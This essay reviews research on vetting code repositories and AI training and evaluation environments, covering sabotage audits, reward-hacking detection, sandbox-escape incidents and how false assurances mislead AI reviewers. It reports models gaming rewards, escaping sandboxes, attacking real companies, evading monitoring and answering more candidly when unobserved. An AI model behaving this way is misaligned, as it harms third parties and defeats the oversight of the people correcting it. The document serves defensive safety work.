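In *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) used coding agents to build 208 attacks in ten real projects, nearly all written in Python. Each attack breaks one of its project's security rules. A working exploit confirmed that each attack succeeded, yet the project's relevant tests still passed.

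In a test of six combinations of review tool and model, the tools detected 50% to 60% of the attacks when they reviewed one pull request at a time, but only 16% to 22% when they reviewed a long series of harmful and harmless changes together. Splitting an attack over several pull requests changed detection by at most five percentage points, much less than increasing the amount of unrelated material under review did.

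That is a problem for a pre-flight check, because the date library arrives as a finished collection of files. The reviewer would do better to compare it with an earlier version that the developer trusts and examine each later change separately. The repository's history can help only if the attacker could not have rewritten it.

Auditing Sabotage Bench, which Gan, Bhatt and colleagues released in April 2026, tests sabotage of machine-learning research. For each of nine existing research codebases, they made an honest version that reproduced a key finding and one or two sabotaged versions that changed it. One codebase came from a study in which a model passes on a preference, such as a liking for owls, to another model through unrelated number sequences. The sabotaged version used different animals and a tenth of the training data, and the effect disappeared.

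Each auditor received a paper and a codebase that had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. The auditor estimated the probability of sabotage and proposed five ranked fixes. Gan and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 with the paper alone, with the code but no experiments, and with permission to run experiments. Human auditors had two hours, including 15 minutes to read the paper, and received an audit by GPT-5.2.

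| Auditor, with experiments | AUROC | Correct fix ranked first | Correct fix among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model | 0.77 | 42% | 53% |
| People with AI assistance | 0.68 | 38% | 54% |

The auditors' success depended heavily on the kind of change. For errors in code or mathematics, Gemini's five proposed fixes nearly always included the right one. Auditors did much worse when the saboteur had made a poor choice of training data, prompts or settings. For four of these design changes, every auditor found the right fix less than 20% of the time. Gan and colleagues think omissions are the hardest to catch, because the auditor has to notice that something important is missing when nothing on the page looks wrong.

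Real research code also contains bugs and odd choices unrelated to sabotage. Gemini, GPT-5.2 and the human auditors were too suspicious of these and mostly put the probability of sabotage above 50%. Opus tended to explain them away and mostly stayed below 50%, even when it had proposed the correct fix. A harness with a fixed 50% threshold would therefore reject too many honest repositories if Gemini or GPT-5.2 were the reviewer, and admit too many sabotaged ones if Opus were. Developers have to set the threshold separately for each reviewer.

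### Sabotage of whole research projects

The three models in that test are no longer the strongest. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, November 2026) includes newer models but sets a different task. For the study, one researcher carried out new AI safety projects from scratch, first honestly and then with the aim of reaching a false conclusion. This produced ten honest and twelve sabotaged records, which included the final report, the code, and logs of file changes and terminal commands.

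Twenty-five people carried out 104 audits of these 22 records. For each audit they had 90 minutes, two audits by Claude Opus 4.8, any other AI tools available by June 2026, and permission to run experiments. Their AUROC was 0.59, which was not significantly better than guessing. They had 155 chances to identify a particular act of sabotage, and they missed it 114 times, partly identified it 14 times and fully identified it 27 times.

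Finding one problem did not lead auditors to the rest. In one project, four of five auditors fully identified a training setting that the saboteur had deliberately made too low, but none identified either of the other two major acts of sabotage.

Newer models scored higher than people, even though they couldn't run experiments and didn't receive the Opus audits:

| Auditor | Sabotage fully identified | Score with half credit for partial answers | Same score, best of two audits |
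|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI assistance | 17.4% | 21.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 31.8% | 40.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.8% | 32.6% | 42.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.8% | 37.1% | 45.5% |

Astra's AUROC was 0.743 and Fable's was 0.731. With only ten projects, the gap between people and models could be due to chance. The figures in the last column depend on somebody being able to pick out the correct diagnosis from two audits, which may be difficult when both also contain wrong ones. Even combined, all the audits by people and models failed to fully identify 13 of the 33 acts of sabotage.

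These AUROCs are not directly comparable with those from Auditing Sabotage Bench. In that benchmark, auditors could trust the overall method described in a published paper and looked for departures from it in the code. In the newer study, the saboteur could choose the method, run the experiments and write the report, so the auditors had no trusted description to compare with the code. They did have a log of how the work developed, which an auditor of a finished codebase normally lacks. Shenoy and colleagues point out that published code may also be easier to audit because a model may remember the original result from its training.

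The models might have done better if they could have run experiments. Shenoy and colleagues cite ResearchArena, another 2026 benchmark, in which monitors detected more sabotage when they could run and probe the finished products, although they still missed some attacks.

### From these studies to a pre-flight check

The sabotage studies set a harder task than vetting in one respect, because their auditors had to distinguish deliberate changes from honest mistakes. Gan and colleagues report that this was often harder than finding something suspicious. The date library's reviewer doesn't need to know anyone's motives. If the setup script sends keys to a server, the harness should refuse to run it, even if a contributor just forgot to remove debugging code.

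Date calculations also have right answers, unlike most choices in experimental design. The reviewer could use a sandbox to run the date library and a trusted alternative on the same inputs, then investigate any differences. A change to the library's logic should therefore be more like the coding errors that Gemini usually found than the design choices it missed. But the attacks in PRWeaver also broke definite rules in ordinary software, and reviewers missed at least 40% of them, so it would be unwise to expect near-perfect results on the date library.

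#### Audit time

The human audits took 90 minutes or two hours, and the Security Lab's procedure can take an hour or two on a medium-sized repository. Few developers would wait that long before an agent started fixing a small bug.

A shorter audit may still be worthwhile. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer caught a large share of known serious problems with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, and that extra computation mainly reduced false alarms. But an earlier version of the reviewer had found those problems, so the test is weak evidence about problems that such reviewers tend to miss. When the reviewer had less computation, its performance also fell faster on code written by a model. The human auditors of research projects had an AUROC of 0.51 after 30 minutes and 0.59 after 90, but the sample was too small to be sure that they improved.

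Users of a popular library could share audits. One organisation could audit a version thoroughly, publish the result with the version's identifier, and then audit only the changes in each later version. The PRWeaver results support this approach, since reviewers did best on one change at a time. Shared audits would not help with a new or obscure repository, which may be where a developer needs an audit most.

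#### Prior suspicion

Auditors in both sabotage studies were told that half of the projects were sabotaged, far more than a developer would expect among real repositories. In the study of research projects, auditors put the probability of sabotage above the 50% threshold in 30 of 55 audits of sabotaged work and 17 of 49 audits of honest work. If only 1% of projects were sabotaged and these rates stayed the same, about 1.6% of the flags would be correct, and the harness would turn away about a third of honest repositories. The rates would probably change, because auditors who expected little sabotage would flag fewer projects and might also search less carefully. A developer could tell a model to search as though half of all repositories were hostile and then set a stricter threshold for acting on its score, though neither study tested that combination.

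#### Planted and natural flaws

Planted flaws let researchers calculate a false-negative rate, but they may not resemble the flaws in real projects. Microsoft's MDASH, a scanner that uses more than 100 specialised agents, found all 21 flaws planted in a private driver with no false alarms, according to iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs*. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings on six open-source projects to 99 checked reports. Some of the discarded findings may have been duplicates or real but minor, so these figures don't give a false-positive rate. Still, the perfect score on one driver is a poor guide to how much work the scanner's output creates elsewhere.

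Sabotage differs from both because a saboteur tries to avoid detection and can choose when to attack. Shenoy and colleagues found that no person or model had even partly identified the sabotage in the attacks that their saboteur had rated hardest to catch. Their main results may therefore overstate how much auditors would catch if a saboteur attacked only when detection looked unlikely. However, that subset contained only two distinct attacks.

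#### Harmless oddities

The date library has at least one known bug, which the developer sent an agent to fix. It probably has others, along with old workarounds and unusual build settings. A reviewer that flagged every flaw would reject almost every repository.

Unusual permissions cause similar errors. The scanner in *Scanning the Harness* initially classified broad permission to use a file-search command as permission to run any program, because the command has an option that can start other programs. Correcting this error removed 62 findings. A reviewer told only to look for anything suspicious could make many such mistakes.

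The Security Lab's rules for its audits offer a partial remedy. The date library's reviewer should have to name the file and line, say what would happen when the agent opened, installed or tested the project, and explain who would be harmed. The reviewer could then report that "this line sends the contents of the key folder to an outside server during installation", which a developer could check in a minute, but not merely that "the build settings look unusual". This rule would miss some subtle changes to program logic, but those can wait for a slower audit before the next release.

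## Checking training and evaluation environments before a model enters them

A company that trains coding agents might use the date library as a training task. An engineer takes a version with a known bug, gives the model the bug report and a shell, and runs the library's tests on whatever the model produces. A gap in those tests would matter little if a developer read the finished patch, but nobody reads most of the patches in training, and the test results determine what the model learns. Even an accidental fault in the tests can therefore do harm.

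### How a fault shapes the model

Such a task is a reinforcement-learning (RL) environment. It consists of a task description, a sandbox in which the model works, and a grader that turns the outcome into a number called the reward. The model attempts the task many times, and training makes highly rewarded attempts more likely. If P(a) is the probability that the model makes attempt a, and R(a) is the reward for it, training pushes up the average reward

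J = Σ P(a) × R(a)

The sum doesn't show how an attempt earned its reward. In reward hacking, a model earns reward without completing the assigned task, for example by writing a date function that returns the right answers only for the dates in the tests.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model attempts a task 100 times. It makes 98 honest attempts, a tenth of which succeed, and uses a hack that always works in the other two. The hack then accounts for 2% of attempts but 17% of rewarded ones, so training reinforces it far more than its frequency suggests. If the task is impossible to solve honestly, perhaps because a broken test rejects correct code, every rewarded attempt is a hack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that environments that allow cheating and environments that can't be solved honestly both contribute disproportionately to misaligned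 behavior.

A model can carry behavior it learned in one faulty environment into others. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even in tasks that didn't mention a reviewer. It had also learned to game a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers. Ordinary software doesn't have this problem, because a bad test in one project doesn't change how a programmer's tools behave in the next.

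### The model trained on 80 hackable environments

To see how much damage hackable environments could do, Anthropic deliberately trained a large Opus-class model on 80 real ones. Monitoring had caught models hacking some of them in earlier training runs, and quality reviewers had found the others hackable. Anthropic then tested the trained model in scenarios where another language model simulated the result of every tool call, so the trained model's actions had no real effects.

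The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems belonging to Anthropic and to third parties. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on building bioweapons when a grader would reward that. It repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. In a September 2026 follow-up, Anthropic simulated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Opus 4.8 variant trained to reward hack carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did.

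This is good evidence that faulty environments can cause severe misbehavior. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the few that a reviewer misses, because the experiment used a high concentration of faulty environments. Other results are milder. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that a model trained only with reinforcement learning exploited flaws in its rewards without becoming egregiously misaligned. An earlier Anthropic study, from 2025, did find severe misalignment, but Anthropic had also trained that model on synthetic documents, which may explain part of the difference. Anthropic could not trace the reasoning behind the worst of its 2026 incidents to a single cause in training.

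### Automated review and the April freeze

Anthropic noticed only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to reward hack, and with that model it began building tools to watch for this behavior. The tools grew from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of all environments before and during training runs. A reviewer can inspect the task, the grader and the sandbox settings before a run, and can also see what the model does with them once the run is underway.

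By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than this system could vet them. A person had to rule on each flagged environment, and faults accumulated faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, wrote a specification that rewards and environments had to meet, and asked each environment's owner to test and repair it. A repaired environment needed a new certification before it could be used in another training run.

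The rebuild also addressed a software misconfiguration that was not specific to any one task. It had caused some runs to train on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. These environments were already in use, so either the earlier review had missed their faults or nobody had acted on its flags. The true share could be higher, since Anthropic acknowledges that some faulty environments still escape detection.

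It also found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. If the automated reviewer has recall r, and people dismiss a share d of its correct flags, the recall of the whole process is

r × (1 − d)

If a reviewer flags 90% of faulty environments but people dismiss a fifth of those correct flags, only 72% of faulty environments are caught. Anthropic gives neither figure. The reviewer's flags probably deserve more trust than a skill scanner's, because faulty training environments are much more common than malicious skills are in most registries. If 10% of environments are faulty, and a reviewer flags 90% of those and 5% of the sound ones, two thirds of its flags would be correct.

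Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Re-certification may help more, because a repaired environment now stays out of training until somebody approves it. When staff fall behind, the backlog delays training instead of letting faults through.

### Generating wrong solutions that pass

A reviewer that only reads a test suite has to guess what it would accept. It can get firmer evidence by trying to cheat. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, audited coding tasks this way:

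1. Claude Sonnet 4 writes a patch that is meant to be wrong but still pass the task's tests.
2. The harness applies the patch in the task's container and runs the project's own tests.
3. If the tests reject the patch, the model uses the failure logs to write better ones, for up to three rounds in all.
4. The task counts as hackable if any of these patches passes.

The audit covered samples from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects, and R2E-Gym, a collection of several thousand coding tasks for training.

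| Collection | Tasks with a clear result | Hackable in the first round | Hackable after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 49 | 9 (18%) | 14 (29%) |
| R2E-Gym | 16 | 4 (25%) | Not tried |

The samples are too small for precise rates. Four in 16 is consistent with a true rate from about 10% to 50%, and the 49 SWE-bench tasks came from only two of that benchmark's twelve repositories. The rates are more likely to be too low than too high, since a stronger model with more attempts would probably break more tasks. But they could be too high if some of the patches are actually correct, because the criterion for success is only that the tests pass. An auditor can confirm that a patch is wrong by finding an input on which it and the reference solution give different answers.

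Rajan also looked at 134 sets of published results on SWE-bench Verified. The models passed hackable tasks more often than robust ones. The gap was 26 percentage points overall and averaged 14 among tasks that people had rated equally difficult, so difficulty explains a good part of it. Rajan takes the remaining gap as a sign that models submit wrong answers that pass. But all 134 results concern the same 49 tasks, and the 14 hackable ones may just be easier in ways the ratings miss.

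The audit is cheap, at about 12 cents per SWE-bench task in model fees, but repairing the faulty tasks is harder. Rajan had a model write extra tests to block the successful patches, and a second model judged whether each new test would work. The judge rated 10 of 11 faulty tasks as repaired. Rajan then ran eight of the approved tests. One worked as intended, one could not be run in that form, and six failed on the correct solution. The judge's reasoning about what each test was supposed to check was good, but it did not detect that the test crashed or expected the wrong result.

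Adding a test that the correct solution fails would have turned a task that models can cheat on into one they cannot solve honestly, which is worse. Rajan therefore ran every new test on the known correct solution before asking the judge. The solution failed 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result. With this filter and repeated attempts, the process repaired 9 of the 11 tasks, according to the judge. The equivalent check for the date library takes seconds, since it only requires confirming that the tests pass on the repaired code and fail on the code with the bug.

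### A rehearsal run

Exploit generation targets wrong patches, but a model might find the answer in a leftover file or alter the grader. A rehearsal run before the real training searches more broadly. The developer tells a model to look for unintended exploits, announce each one with a fixed marker and an explanation, and then use it. RL training in this mode makes the model better at finding exploits, and the developer can locate them by searching for the markers. The developer checks which exploits are real, fixes them and repeats the process until no new ones appear. The real run then starts afresh with a normal prompt. To discourage false alarms, the developer can add a bonus to the reward for each real exploit and subtract a little for each spurious one.

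The method has had very little testing, but EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* offers some indirect support. EleutherAI tried many forms of RL on Qwen 3 models, mostly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the models learned to reward hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. EleutherAI considered such a prompt too unlike ordinary training for its own study, but an auditor could use one because the aim is to find faults by any means. The result also suggests that ordinary training of a small model would be a poor test of an environment meant for a larger model.

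An explicit instruction may become more necessary as models improve, because a model that declines to use an exploit leaves less evidence of it in its training record. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

A rehearsal works best for hacks that require deliberate reasoning. If human raters reward flattery, a model can become more flattering without working out that flattery raises its reward, so it would have nothing to report. The developer should not deploy the rehearsal model, because it has practiced reward hacking for a whole run, as the model trained on 80 faulty environments did.

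### The evaluation incidents of July 2026

An evaluation environment also has a task, a sandbox and a grader, but its purpose is to measure the model. A fault in the environment can spoil the measurement, and a fault in the sandbox can also give the model access to systems unrelated to the test.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what happened when nobody caught such a fault. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a fictional target and retrieving secret data. The prompt said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the environments.

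Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found that models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts its first search had missed.

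A developer can't count on a model to notice that its sandbox is open and stop. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models seemed to mistake the real systems for part of the exercise. It revised that view in September. Mythos 5 had ignored strong evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make the evidence clearer, the model still took offensive actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

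A short program inside the sandbox could have detected the basic fault by trying to connect to a few outside addresses. Anthropic lists careful validation of every internet path among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

Such a check would not have helped in a similar case at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had enabled internet access deliberately. The sandbox matched its specification, so a reviewer would have had to question the specification itself to catch the problem.

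### The checks Anthropic asks of its partners

Anthropic now asks every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to follow a set of practices. Several of them amount to vetting the environment:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model itself, the access keys stay outside, and the partner verifies this before every evaluation.
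- The model under test examines the sandbox. It first analyzes the configuration and then actually tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, and the test runs without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.
- The partner confirms that the challenge has a solution.
- The prompt lists what is in scope, and states limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as facts ("You do not have internet access").

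The third check is easy to overlook. In two of the three July incidents, the model turned to outside systems after it had trouble reaching its intended target. An impossible task can therefore lead a model to look outside its sandbox, as well as teach it to cheat. The fourth check limits the harm if the others fail. An instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open, but a false statement gives the model a reason to treat whatever it finds as simulated.

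### What a missed sandbox fault can lead to

Anthropic has since measured how models behave in a faulty sandbox. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an evaluation that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. The evaluation has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, all inside a hardened outer sandbox, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). The prompts contain no instruction to leave the flawed sandbox and no permission to use anything outside it.

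Siren distinguishes reaching outside the sandbox from misuse, which is using what is outside it without a reasonable claim to permission. Mythos 5 committed misuse in 25.8% of tests and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. The Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 did so in 0.6% to 1.6% of tests, although they still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32%.

Even at a misuse rate of 0.6%, 200 independent runs would have a 70% chance of producing at least one case. Siren's scenarios are deliberately tempting, so real rates should be lower, and Anthropic warns against reading the rates measured in Siren as real-world probabilities.

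Models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when the system prompt described the sandbox, stated its limits and told them to stop and report when they lacked permission. Anthropic also gave the models a tool for reporting sandbox faults and turned on auto mode's action checks. With all three measures, misuse fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models. Anthropic says these measures do not replace configuring and patching the sandbox properly.

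### When the acting model reviews its own environment

In Anthropic's sandbox check, the model that will act in the sandbox also reviews it, because the developer wants to know whether this particular model can get out or cheat. A weaker reviewer may miss a flaw that the stronger model would find.

The model's incentives are the main difficulty. Suppose that an exploit earns a reward of 1 if nobody notices it and 0 if somebody does, that the chance of detection is d, and that reporting the exploit earns B. A model that cared only about reward would report it when

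B > 1 − d

An ordinary grader gives no reward for reporting a fault, so B, the reward for a report, is 0, and a model expects more reward from staying silent unless detection is certain. Raising B within the training task could draw the model away from the work itself. If successful work earns a reward of 1 but honest attempts succeed only a tenth of the time, a model that could reliably find faults would get more reward from looking for them than from working whenever B exceeded 0.1. It makes more sense to ask for faults in a separate session, where finding them is the whole task.

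Penalizing a model for getting caught can also train it to avoid detection. Anthropic modified the classifier that monitors its RL environments for sandbox escapes for this reason.

Training can also reward a model for stopping. In some of Anthropic's environments, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model is rewarded only if it accepts failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early environments like these and one without them. It released the one trained without them, partly because employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake, and a later experiment with more such environments reduced the model's biased reasoning. An impossible task can usefully teach a model to stop, but it is a fault if the grader rewards only success, so the reviewer has to read the task and the grader together.

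Current models' accounts of their own conduct can still depend on the audience, even though the models do not simply maximize reward. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about the July incident, the model admitted possible harm more readily if told that no outside observer would see its answer. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were more forthright, but Anthropic asked them about another model's actions rather than their own.

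When the vetting model reports a fault, the developer does not have to trust it, because the claim is easy to test. For example, if the model submits a patch that passes a date library's tests but gives the wrong day for 29 February, the developer can run the patch to confirm that the tests miss the error. A report that the tests are sound cannot be checked this way, and the model may have searched badly or failed to report a fault it found. The developer therefore still needs other attackers to try the same environment, and ordinary code to confirm that the reference solution passes and the network is closed.

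## How the inspected material can mislead the reviewer

The material a reviewer inspects can lead it to a wrong verdict in two ways. The reviewer may obey an instruction in the material, for example by ending the review early. It may also believe a false claim. In the date library, a comment above the setup script might claim that a security team has already checked the script's network call. A reviewer that believes the comment may check that line less carefully.

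Typed output limits the first effect but does little against the second, where the harm comes from the wrong verdict itself. In the invoice-sorting example from the design-patterns paper by Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), a hostile file that tricks the model is only treated like a real invoice, whereas an attacker who gets a hostile repository labelled "safe" has succeeded.

Filters that look for injected instructions don't help much either, because a false assurance isn't an instruction. It also doesn't require an attacker, since an honest maintainer may have written the comment two years ago, when it was true.

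### Willingness to flag and ability to discriminate

If a reviewer catches fewer harmful items after reading reassuring text, it may have become worse at telling harmful items from harmless ones, or less willing to flag anything. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes/no judgements, measures the two separately. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models that check other models' work. Discriminability, written d′, is how different flawed and sound work look to the reviewer. The criterion, c, is how flawed work must look before the reviewer flags it.

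If H is the share of harmful items the reviewer flags and F is the share of harmless ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A higher c means that the reviewer needs more evidence before it flags something.

Suppose a reviewer flags 80% of harmful repositories and 30% of harmless ones. Its d′ is 0.842 + 0.524, or about 1.37. Reassuring comments then reduce these rates to 60% and about 13%. The new d′ is 0.253 + 1.113, still about 1.37, but c has risen from −0.16 to 0.43. The reviewer can tell the two kinds apart as well as before, but it has become more lenient.

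A developer could correct this by lowering the threshold, provided that every repository contained the same comments. An attacker has more reason to add them than an honest maintainer does. If only the harmful repositories contain them, the rates are different:

| Repositories with reassuring comments | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | d′ over all repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 30% | 1.37 |
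| All | 60% | 13% | 1.37 |
| Harmful ones only | 60% | 30% | 0.78 |

In the last row, the reviewer catches fewer harmful repositories but raises no fewer false alarms. To catch 80% of harmful repositories again, the developer would have to lower the threshold so far that the reviewer flagged about 53% of harmless ones. A change in willingness alone can therefore do as much damage as a loss of ability.

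### Reputations, task wording and earlier verdicts

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) kept the code fixed and changed only the text around it. Eight models judged 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions from the PrimeVul dataset, 435 harmless counterparts, and 2,212 vulnerable Python and Java samples. The surrounding text described the author as experienced or inexperienced, worded the task in different ways, or reported the result of an earlier check. The models had to answer yes or no in a fixed format, yet these cues changed the verdicts of all eight. Of 144 differences in recall, 133 were statistically significant.

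The table shows how the share of flagged C and C++ functions changed when the prompt said that an automated analysis had marked the code "vulnerable" instead of "safe":

| Model | Change for vulnerable functions | Change for harmless functions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | +40.9 points | +44.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +28.1 points | +32.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4.3 points | +5.3 points |
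| GPT 5.2 | −9.3 points | −10.9 points |

GPT 5.2 reacted against the stated verdict, but the two columns are nearly equal for all four models. The same pattern held across the whole C and C++ test, where false positives changed by about 0.99 points for each one-point change in recall. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that context makes a model more or less willing to flag code without making it better at finding vulnerabilities. The models' explanations support this. GPT 5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions only when the prompt attributed them to a senior security engineer, and it named the real flaw in just two of them.

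However, these models were poor at telling vulnerable functions from harmless ones even with a neutral prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 73.1% of the vulnerable functions and 63.5% of the harmless ones, which gives a d′ of only about 0.27. The study therefore can't show how the same cues would affect a reviewer that was good at the task. *Represented but misread* (2026) offers more general support for separating shifts in the criterion from changes in d′. Attempts to bias a model reliably shifted the criterion in all 14 comparisons where it had room to move, but reliably shifted d′ in only three of them.

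Some change in willingness is reasonable. If new contributors really do submit harmful code more often, a reviewer should need less evidence to flag their work. Suppose a developer says that 80% of items are harmful instead of 20%. An ideal reviewer would raise its log-odds that any given item is harmful by

ln[(0.8/0.2) ÷ (0.2/0.8)] = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

In *Represented but misread*, base models, which have no assistant training, moved by only 6% to 51% of the ideal amount when the prompt stated such shares. Models can therefore underreact to a fact the developer supplies and also react to a reputation the attacker made up. A reviewer should see an author's reputation only if the harness has established it from a source the author can't edit.

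Developers can also bias their own reviewers through the wording of the task, which had the largest average effect in Shahriar and colleagues' study. When the prompt said that correctly identifying safe code would prevent delays, recall on the C and C++ functions averaged about 25 points lower than with neutral wording. Asking for violations of coding guidelines raised recall by about 16 points but also increased false alarms. A developer should measure a reviewer's error rates with the exact prompt the reviewer will receive, and again after any change.

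### False assurances and false alarms

A prior verdict of "safe" gives the reviewer nothing specific to check. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) instead tested specific claims that a model could compare with the code. They gave models PrimeVul functions with notes in the style of a static analyser. A false assurance reported a missing safety check as present, and a false alarm reported an existing check as missing. For comparison, they gave the same models true notes about the same operations. The full study used 916 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, eleven model configurations and 16,572 audits.

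The researchers measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

assurance shift = P("safe" with false assurance) − P("safe" with true notes)

alarm shift = P("vulnerable" with false alarm) − P("vulnerable" with true notes)

The researchers computed the assurance shift on vulnerable functions and the alarm shift on repaired ones. In the main test, on seven models not used to develop the measure, the assurance shift averaged +0.11 and the alarm shift −0.06. The difference, calculated before rounding, was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). False assurances significantly reduced vulnerability detection in four of the seven models, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

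The reason seems to be that a model looks for a check when told it is missing (an alarm) but accepts a claim that it exists (an assurance). One DeepSeek model disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate call to check each claim, it refuted 79% of those in the false alarms and 76% of those in the false assurances. It could therefore refute most of the false assurances but usually didn't try.

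The same model also rejected 45% of the true warnings. A reviewer that receives another scanner's findings may therefore dismiss real problems as well as believe false assurances.

The prompt probably encouraged some of this trust. It told the models that the analysis was exact for the function's own code, so they were partly following instructions when they believed a note. The results are strong evidence about faulty reports from a tool that the developer trusts, and weaker evidence about comments in a stranger's repository. The results also don't allow a separate d′ for each kind of false note, because false assurances appeared only with vulnerable functions and false alarms only with repaired ones.

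Assurances that material has been checked can also lead a reviewer to reject correct material. Chen and colleagues had five models check restaurant recommendations against a user's criteria. Some recommendations came with a detailed account of how an assistant had verified them, and the accounts of wrong recommendations were partly false. The models caught 99.3% of the errors without any account and 100% with the most detailed one. But as the accounts became more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that one model wrongly flagged rose from 58% to 96%. The evidence against each wrong recommendation was in the prompt, in a short list of reviews. In a repository, the evidence that a comment is false may be in another file, and the reviewer has to decide to look for it.

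### Why misleading comments had little effect in one study

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) reports the most reassuring results. Thornton wrote 100 short code samples, each with one vulnerability, and prepared up to eight versions of each that differed only in their comments. Some versions had no comments, some had accurate ones, and others claimed in various ways that the code was safe. In the main comparison, deliberately misleading comments changed eight models' miss rates by between −5 and +4 percentage points relative to code without comments, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Thornton also tested three kinds of more elaborate deception on 30 of the samples, and they worked no better.

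This is good evidence that such comments have little effect on the strongest models when the examples are short and clear, but it is less conclusive for the weaker models. LLaMA 3.3 missed 12 vulnerabilities only when the misleading comments were present and 11 only when they were absent. With that much variation, the comments' effect on its misses could be anywhere from a reduction of about 8 points to an increase of about 10.

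Several differences probably explain why Shahriar and colleagues, and Liu and Gao, found larger effects:

- **The task.** Thornton's commercial models found 89% to 96% of the vulnerabilities in uncommented code, so most of their judgements were not close. PrimeVul's repaired functions often differ from the vulnerable ones by a single check. Shahriar and colleagues also found that statements about the author changed recall by 17.0 points for flaws that take reasoning to find, but by 8.6 for those with a recognisable pattern.
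- **The cue.** Thornton put the claims in comments within the code. The other two studies put them in the prompt around the code, where a model has more reason to treat them as coming from the developer.
- **The scoring.** Thornton counted a vulnerability as found if the answer contained one of a set of keywords. A model could mention the problem, add that it was probably harmless and still score a detection. The PrimeVul studies required a definite verdict. Thornton also didn't measure false positives, so the results can't show whether the comments changed the models' general willingness to flag code.
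- **The attacker's effort.** Thornton's comments were fixed in advance. According to Liu and Gao's summary of related work, deception that an attacker refines over repeated attempts succeeds far more often than fixed templates do.

Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company found real scripts on its platform written to influence reviewers. As with tests of text filters, a low success rate for fixed attacks doesn't show how well a reviewer would resist an attacker who could keep trying. A private reviewer has some advantage over a public scanner, because an attacker who can't see its verdicts has less to learn from.

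### Presenting the material as data

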